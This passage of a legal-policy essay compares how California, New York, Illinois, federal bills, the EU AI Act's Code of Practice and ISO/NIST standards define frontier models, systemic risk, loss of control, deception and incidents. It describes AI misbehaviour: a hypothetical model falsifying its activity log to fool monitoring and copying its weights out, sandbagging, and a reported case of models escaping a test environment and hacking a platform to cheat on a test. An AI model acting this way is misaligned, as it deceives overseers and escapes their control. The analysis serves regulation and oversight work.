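A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The clause on civil penalties also applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones can't be fined under it for neglecting their duties.

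### How California can update its definitions

SB 53 gives the California Department of Technology the job of reviewing three of these definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Foundation model" is not on the list. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and further ones every year after that. The department has to consider:

- thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance
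- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the definition will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the result

The last three favour a measure like compute over a measure of danger, for much the same reasons Heim and Koessler gave for using compute as a first filter.

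Under the statute, the department should recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Here the legislature uses "frontier" in its ordinary sense, as a standard for judging its own definition. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model in California today, even if a hundred others are better, but if it became common for models that far behind to qualify, the department would have reason to recommend a change. This resembles Carnap's explication, in which a stipulated meaning is still judged against the central uses of the word.

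The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General rewrite them by regulation, but the final version requires a vote of the Legislature for any change. The EU, by contrast, lets the Commission amend its threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still lists which companies such a law should cover among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

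### New York and Illinois

New York has already changed its definition of "frontier model" once. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The term also covered a model made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller one's compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute to train such models.

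The governor negotiated changes with the legislature before signing that version on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the amendment's purpose in its full title as closer alignment with California. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has California's definitions of "foundation model", "frontier model" and "frontier developer" almost word for word, and the same $500 million revenue test.

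The amendment removed some models from the law, although neither the models nor the technology had changed in those three months. A distilled model whose training cost $6 million could be a frontier model under the first version. Under the second, it counts only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations, which would cost far more than $6 million. Supporters of the first version could object that the amendment left out models that may be nearly as capable as the models they were distilled from. They couldn't object that it got the meaning of "frontier model" wrong, because the phrase in the act means whatever the act defines it to mean.

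The New York text still differs from California's in its duties, penalties, scope and rulemaking powers. For example, developers generally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. An office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, though the text doesn't specifically allow it to change the definitions. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any updates to the act it recommends. The amended act takes effect on 1 January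 2027.

The act uses at least one term that it does not define. A section on registration sets penalties for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current filing. The act defines "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", but not "large frontier model". A court would probably take the term to mean a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer.

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute line and revenue test, with a few changes in wording:

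- A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". California's phrase about what the person has used or intends to use is missing, so it is less clear whether a company that modifies another's model can count the original developer's compute as somebody else's.
- Giving a model to a third party mainly for research does not count as deploying it. California and New York make this exception only for developing or evaluating the model.
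- "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, and "artificial intelligence model" has no definition of its own.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers don't need a published framework or an independent audit until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because companies offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. That seems right about what companies will do, but each definition still legally applies only to its own act, and any of the three legislatures could change its version on its own.

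### The federal proposals

Congress has not defined "frontier model" in any law of this kind. Two proposals from 2026, both led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would define it.

They released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft. Obernolte said he wanted comments before its formal introduction (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the same group of representatives introduced the part about frontier models as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January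 2027.

Both proposals use 10^26 operations, but they differ from the states, and from each other, on which developers to cover.

| | Status | "Frontier developer" | "Large frontier developer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Trains a frontier model | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Same | Same |
| Illinois | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same, in slightly different words | Same |
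| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Trains a frontier model and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Trains a frontier model and operates in interstate or foreign commerce | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a third tier, the "very large frontier developer", for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

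A start-up might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and over three years spend $3 billion on AI and earn $100 million a year. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one under the three state laws and the discussion draft, while under the FRONTIER Act it would be large. If it had no revenue yet, the discussion draft would not treat it as a frontier developer. A test based on spending suits this industry better than one based only on revenue, since a company can build a very capable model long before it has much to sell. But the FRONTIER Act requires both spending and revenue, so a developer with rich investors and few customers would stay in the lowest tier.

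The proposals also define "AI model" differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines it as a set of parameter values or weights that specify a mathematical function, which is close to how a machine-learning researcher would use the term. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition from an existing federal law and gives "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the same meaning. Its definition of a foundation model also includes the condition that the model is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A researcher would not include that condition, but the drafters did because Congress's power to regulate commerce is the usual basis for a law like this.

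Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to choose levels that cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. These requirements could conflict. If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, meeting the stated aim would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set.

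Either proposal would also affect the state definitions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the earlier draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. A ceiling would probably prevent states from extending duties of this kind to models below 10^26. SB 53 already gives way where federal law preempts it, and it requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the act's purposes.

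The executive branch has adopted a similar term, but bases it on cyber capabilities instead of compute. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term. The order instead directed agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities by 1 August, which would determine whether a model qualifies. This test could catch a dangerous model that used little compute, which the state laws can't do. But developers can't look up the criteria of a classified test, whereas they can estimate their own compute in advance. Participation is voluntary, so a company that disputes the result can decline to take part.

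### One model on both sides of the Atlantic

The 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. EU law therefore presumes that it carries systemic risk, and its provider has the extra duties unless it rebuts the presumption. In California, the same model used only 36% of the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so its developer has no duties under SB 53 because of this model, even if its revenue is in the billions. The same will be true in New York and Illinois from January.

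If the developer trained the model further, with another 6.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model under the American definition. The totals under the Commission's guidelines and SB 53 might also differ slightly for the same model, because the guidelines count the compute a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, while SB 53 lists the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention data generation.

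A model can also fall within the American class but outside the European one, so neither class contains the other. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and it performs poorly. If the Commission accepts that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the model leaves the EU's class but remains a frontier model in California. A writer who treats "frontier model" and "model with systemic risk" as equivalent would misclassify both examples.

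The EU and California could agree on the 400-billion-parameter model's compute, test scores and potential harm and still classify it differently, because each law stipulates a meaning for its own purposes. Their classifications therefore do not contradict each other. The EU and California do disagree about how much compute should trigger extra duties, which is a question of policy. Evidence about the risks of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would bear on whether a regulator has good reasons for choosing either threshold, but it would not show that either law had misdescribed what a frontier model or a systemic risk is.

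The differences between American and European definitions are mostly an administrative problem for a developer, which has to describe the same weights and training record in two sets of legal terms. Some legislators have looked for a way around this. As introduced in February, a separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would let a developer satisfy certain requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules. Illinois would then recognise compliance with European duties without adopting the European definitions.

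A definition applies in another jurisdiction only when that jurisdiction adopts it. New York and Illinois adopted California's wording in their own statutes, and the 10^26 threshold remained in use after the federal order ended because state legislators wrote it into state law. SB 53 does not currently provide a similar way to adopt the EU's 10^25 threshold. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of "frontier model", it must take into account thresholds in international standards and federal rules, but the statute does not mention the laws of other countries.

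## How do legal texts define risk, loss of control and deception?

Once a model belongs to one of these legal classes, its developer has to assess certain dangers and report certain incidents. Lawmakers took many of the names for these from AI safety research. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to look for loss of control, misalignment and deception in their models, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases of loss of control and deception. Both texts change the researchers' meanings. The Code's terms are broad because it tends to leave out conditions that researchers would expect, while SB 53 narrows its terms by adding conditions about deaths, injuries and money.

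### The Code's four risks

The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk. Appendix 1 supplies the list of dangers that the AI Act's definition lacks, in the form of four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
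- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

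Signatories must always assess these four risks. They also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The appendix gives examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, harm to non-human welfare and the concentration of power.

The Code's wording on weapons and cyberattacks is close to research practice. Researchers who test for these dangers often measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The Code refers to significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they could achieve. It sets no baseline, though, so a provider has to choose whether to compare its model with a search engine, a textbook or last year's models.

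### Extreme risks or fundamental rights

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say in their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they worked on it for nine months. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, describes a dispute during the negotiations over what "systemic risk" should cover. One side wanted the term to focus on extreme dangers to society or to human existence. The other wanted equal concern for fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

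Both sides had support in the Act. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights, and violations of them are more likely to happen soon and affect many vulnerable people. But the same article requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and much older models can also produce biased or invented answers. Including rights would also have made it harder for providers to predict their costs.

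The Code's list of four categories seems to have been in place by its third draft. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based its sample company policy, the *Safety and Security Framework*, mainly on that draft, and the policy has the same four categories.

Hacker and colleagues call the final text a compromise, but it favours the first side. Providers start from five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but the list of specified risks mentions those rights only in its entry on manipulation. A provider can still identify large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk in the open-ended part of the assessment, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the EU's AI Office will pay much attention to it there.

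Much of this result comes from the words "specific to", which can be read in at least three ways. Suppose a new model's advice on job applicants disadvantages one ethnic group, and a model from three years ago does the same just as often.

1. If a risk is specific only when older models lack that whole category of risk, discrimination is not systemic. But older models can also give some help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so very little would be left.
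2. If a risk is specific when it is much greater in the most advanced models, help with biological weapons can qualify and this case of discrimination does not.
3. If a risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, whether or not older models share them, both can qualify.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the second reading is right even though they would prefer a more open formulation, which makes their conclusion more convincing. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and a recital that describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

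Hacker and colleagues therefore object mainly to the Act, which they argue should define systemic risk separately from the criteria that decide which providers have extra duties. A legislature may have good reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement, but those reasons don't show that other models can't cause systemic harm. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others. The Act's definition presents a choice about whom to regulate as a finding about which models are dangerous.

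### Systemic risk in finance and platform law

The phrase "systemic risk" had two other legal meanings in Europe before the AI Act. In finance, it refers to failures that spread. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited definitions, describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Economists developed the idea partly from the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks brought down others. A 2010 EU regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy.

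In finance, systemic risk depends on how institutions are connected. The AI Act instead attributes it to the capabilities of individual models. The Act keeps part of the older meaning by requiring that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain".

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has no general definition of systemic risk. It instead lists what very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to assess:

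- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The platform law lists fundamental rights as a separate category of risk, while the Code does not include them among its four specified risks. Unlike the Code, the platform law attributes risk to a platform's design, use and reach, regardless of how advanced its technology is.

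The same event can be a systemic risk in one of the three senses of the term but not in the others. If hundreds of banks used one mid-sized language model to assess loans, and a fault in it stopped lending across Europe for a week, a financial regulator would recognise a systemic risk. It would probably not be one under the AI Act, because the model is far behind the best and the danger comes from how many banks rely on it. Nor would it be one under the Digital Services Act, because no large platform is involved. If a similarly unremarkable image model flooded a huge social network with fake nude pictures, that would be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, but probably not in the other two senses.

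Another difficulty is that the AI Act refers to a "significant impact on the Union market", which, read narrowly, would exclude a harm to dignity or democracy that costs businesses nothing. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of what makes up a market under EU law. The Act's wording partly supports this reading, because it allows the impact to be "due to" negative effects on those rights, but they admit that this doesn't settle the matter.

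### Misalignment and deception in the Code

Besides the four risks, Appendix 1 lists model features that could give rise to systemic risk. Some are capabilities, such as planning far ahead. Others are "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The ten entries for propensities include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, a tendency to "hallucinate", discriminatory bias, lawlessness, "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems.

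The Code defines hardly any of these terms. Its glossary has entries for "best practice", "scaling law" and "system prompt", but none for misalignment, power-seeking or human values. Several of the terms appear in quotation marks, which suggests that the drafters borrowed them and did not want to vouch for them. The Code properly explains only one propensity, lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. This is a legal concept, and alignment researchers seldom use the word.

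The Code improves a little on the Act's treatment of misalignment. Jha and colleagues complained that the Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating the competing senses of "alignment". The Code separates intent, which is close to what Christiano calls intent alignment, from values. But it doesn't settle whose intent counts when a developer, a business customer and a user want different things. Its only example of misalignment with values is "disregard for fundamental rights". This makes the entry easier to apply, because a European lawyer can look up fundamental rights in a charter, but it is narrower than the researchers' problem, where human values might mean whatever people care about, on which they disagree.

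The Code's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviour in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight. One example is a model that detects a test and deliberately performs worse, which researchers call sandbagging. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive minimum, so such evasion always counts as deception.

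Researchers usually require more than a false belief to call something deception. A common condition is that the model causes the belief because doing so serves some goal, and some researchers also require that the model in some way represent the truth. The first half of the Code's definition has neither condition. A model that regularly invents court cases and leads lawyers to believe in them would fit this half, because it systematically produces false beliefs in others. The drafters probably didn't mean to cover this, since they list hallucination as a separate propensity. Leaving out goals has a practical advantage, because an inspector can observe what a model led people to believe much more easily than why it did so.

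### Loss of control in the Code

Researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to this danger. The Code's description, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", leaves out whether people can regain control. A model that ignored its shutdown command for an hour could fit that description, though the risk would still have to be large enough to count as systemic. Elsewhere, the Code lists irreversibility as one of six characteristics that may contribute to a systemic risk, but doesn't require it.

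The description also leaves two questions open. The first is how reliably people must have been able to direct a model before they can be said to lose control of it, since nobody can direct today's models with complete reliability. The second is whether "humans" means the developer, the user or anyone at all. A company that publishes a model's weights loses control in the sense that it can no longer shut down other people's copies, but humans may not have lost control, since each of those people can still switch off their own copy.

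The Code then lists possible sources of loss of control, including misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. This is a fair summary of what alignment researchers worry about, but it makes the Code's description of loss of control depend partly on the undefined words in its list of propensities.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

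SB 53 relies more on numbers. In the enacted text, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

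- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than research on global catastrophes does, and it counts only certain causes. In that research, the word usually suggests deaths in the millions or the collapse of a civilisation, and few researchers would call a disaster that killed 60 people a global catastrophe.

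The requirement of a single incident excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. Suppose a model working alone steals $3 million from each of 400 companies, or $1.2 billion in total. If each theft is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have made it easier to add up the losses. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces a definition that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

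The same draft referred to a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a frontier model at every step and destroys $2 billion worth of equipment, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, though the legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking among the malicious uses that concern it. Under the Code, a model that enables such attacks presents a risk of cyber offence. California's list omits manipulation, the Code's fourth risk.

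The act also has four exclusions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from combining the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The fourth exclusion is that a fall in the value of shares isn't damage to property, so it doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion for public information resembles the researchers' idea of uplift, but the other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

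### Critical safety incidents

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of four things:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), if it kills or injures anyone.
2. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone.
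4. The use of deceptive techniques by a frontier model to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. Theft of the weights does not count by itself, even though the thief could do a great deal with them later. The Code's glossary uses a much wider sense, in which "(self-)exfiltration" includes mere access to the weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised person, even if nobody is injured.

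SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. It uses that phrase when describing incidents and "evading the control" when describing catastrophic risk, and the two may not mean the same thing. A model does the evading, whereas a developer can lose control because of a power failure or a forgotten password. A forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, summarises the clause on evasion as "loss of control", as most people in the field would, but a court might ask why the legislature chose different words.

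"Deceptive techniques" is also undefined, but the rest of the clause narrows the term. The deception must be aimed at the developer and at its controls or monitoring, so a model that lies only to customers is not covered here. Researchers would recognise this as a central case of what they fear, a model that hides its behaviour from the people who oversee it. Most of them would call it deception even if no one could connect it to 50 deaths.

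These limits were added late in the bill's progress. In the July draft, unauthorised access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident with or without an injury, loss of control counted if it caused financial damage, and deception did not have to demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that amendments to "address opposition concerns" had restricted certain categories to incidents that result in harm. One change widened the bill by lowering the death threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. Legislators were negotiating over what companies would have to report, and the changes don't show that anyone had changed their mind about what deception is.

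The old wording still causes confusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026) describes the duty as covering unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". For loss of control, that description is closer to the July draft than to the law.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the definition in its chapter on whistleblowers is broader than the one that determines what a company must report. In the whistleblower chapter, the clause on weights includes damage to property, and all four clauses apply to foundation models below the compute threshold. The chapter uses the term to identify which employees are protected, namely those whose job involves the risk of such incidents.

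### One incident under each text

Suppose a company sells an AI model in California and the EU. The model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the company also uses it for its own programming. The model writes false entries in its activity log so that the monitoring software shows nothing unusual, and copies its weights to a rented server. Engineers discover the copy three days later and switch it off. Nobody is hurt, and the server costs the company $40,000.

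Safety researchers would readily call this deception and self-exfiltration, and many would call it a brief loss of control. The legal texts classify it differently.

| Text | Term | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Deception | Yes, the model evaded oversight |
| Code of Practice | (Self-)exfiltration | Yes |
| Code of Practice | Loss of control | Yes, as evidence of a risk the provider must assess |
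| AI Act | Serious incident | Probably not, but the Code creates some doubt |
| SB 53 | Exfiltration of weights | No, nobody was injured |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 | Loss of control | No, nobody was injured |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, July draft | Exfiltration and deception | Yes, under both |
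| Digital Services Act | Systemic risk | No, no large platform is involved |
| EU financial regulation | Systemic risk | No, the financial system is unaffected |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead to one of four results, such as serious harm to health or property, and a $40,000 bill would probably not qualify. The Code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Yet its reporting timetable gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". This could mean that the copying itself is reportable, or it could just set a deadline for breaches that are already serious incidents under the Act. The second reading has the better legal basis because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, though a cautious company would report the copying anyway.

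In California, whether the company must file a report depends on the condition about catastrophic risk. The company could argue that a copy on a rented server does not show how 50 people could die. An official could reply that a model able to hide its actions and copy itself is much better at evading control, which is one of the statute's three routes to catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company makes the first judgement because it decides whether to file.

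If the copy had overloaded a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, the exfiltration would plainly be a critical safety incident, and the loss of control probably would be too, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. Researchers use these words mainly to classify behaviour, because they want to understand it before it does damage, whereas most of California's definition classifies results.

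In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. There were no known deaths or injuries, so only the clause on deception could easily have applied, and that clause also requires an increase in catastrophic risk.

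OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* says that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require one. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One possible obstacle is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before release.

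An incident outside SB 53's definition can still lead to legal trouble, because the act leaves duties under other laws in place. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, blaming a lack of safeguards for the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state in August to require monitoring of models during development for incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Its request describes what a model does and sets no minimum number of injuries, so it is closer to the July draft than to the law California passed.

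## When does a definition in a technical standard bind anyone?

A definition in a technical standard binds nobody until something outside the standard gives it legal force. A statute can cite it, a contract can require it, or a law can protect companies that follow it. This matters for AI because legislators leave many terms for standards writers to define. The AI Act, for example, defines "risk" in terms of harm but does not define "harm". It also requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have appropriate "accuracy" and "robustness", but defines neither term.

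### How standards bodies write definitions

Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish many of the best-known technical standards. Experts from national standards bodies write the drafts, and those bodies vote on them. In 2022 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology, so that other standards could borrow its definitions.

ISO's drafting rules are stricter about form than most legislatures are. A definition has to be a phrase that could replace the term in a sentence, so it starts without "a" or "the" and ends without a full stop. It must not contain a requirement, just as Canadian drafters keep rules of conduct out of definitions. A committee that alters a borrowed definition has to cite the original and describe the change.

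European standards writers follow similar conventions when they borrow from the AI Act. One example is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a quality management standard (EN 18286) from CEN, one of the European standards bodies. Its October 2025 draft, partly reproduced by an online standards shop, takes its definition of "AI system" from Article 3 but drops the opening "a" and changes "may" to "can". The Act describes a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In a standard, "may" expresses permission, so a reader used to standards might have read the definition as permitting systems to adapt. The committee also added a note that not every AI system has this ability.

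Readers can work out what a requirement covers by replacing each defined term with its definition. The draft defines a "hazard" as a "potential source of harm", so a company told to list every hazard has to list every potential source of harm. "Harm" means injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, so the list would be much longer than an engineer used to machine safety might expect.

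The draft takes other definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, and some of them differ from how machine-learning researchers use the terms. A "prediction" is the primary output of an AI system, whether or not it concerns the future, so a translated sentence and a synthetic image both count. "Inference" is reasoning from known premises to conclusions, whereas researchers usually mean running a trained model, as in "inference compute". The committee anticipated at least one such confusion and noted that "validation" is not directly related to the validation data sets of machine learning.

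ISO/IEC 22989 also defines "AI system", referring to objectives that humans have defined. The AI Act's definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which could include an objective the system picked up in training that nobody wrote down. The European committee used the Act's definition.

### NIST's vocabulary

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes AI guidance that companies are generally free to ignore. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and takes several of their definitions from ISO documents.

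| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required under given conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists unauthorised access and use, and withstands unexpected events or changes in its environment |
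| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with it can get information about it and its outputs, so that someone can answer for them |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it works and what its outputs mean in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | It helps to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users address harmful bias and discrimination |

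The meaning of "safe" depends largely on the "defined conditions" somebody chooses. A company could define the conditions for a medical chatbot as use by adults, then call the chatbot safe even if it recommended dangerous doses to children. The definition also leaves out discrimination, which NIST puts under fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on both problems as AI safety.

NIST's July 2024 companion document on generative AI, AI 600-1, uses "confabulation" for confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and gives "hallucination" as a colloquial name for it. Some commenters had objected that words like "hallucination" attribute human characteristics to a machine. "Confabulation" is largely open to the same objection, since neurologists use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections. But it is a closer comparison, because a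 model that invents a court case is filling a gap, while hallucination is a fault of perception.

NIST's vocabulary of attacks, AI 100-2, has a final edition from March 2025. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, it describes three main classes:

- **Evasion:** the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker corrupts the training data or the model.
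- **Privacy attacks:** the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model.

For generative models, AI 100-2 separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. Engineers often call both "prompt injection", but the two attacks need different defences. A company can ban an abusive user, whereas in an indirect attack the user may be the victim.

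NIST's glossary, The Language of Trustworthy AI (2023), collects other people's definitions, often several for one term, with a source for each. It is useful for finding where experts disagree. But a law could not sensibly require companies to comply with it, because a system might meet one definition of a term but not another.

NIST has recently started drafting text for standards bodies. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a pilot project in which NIST collects comments on a topic, writes a thorough preliminary draft, called a “zero draft”, and submits the final version to a standards organisation. NIST released the initial version of the first zero draft, on public documentation for AI, in July 2026. Wording that NIST suggests could become part of a standard, and then of a law that cites the standard.

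### Changes at NIST since 2025

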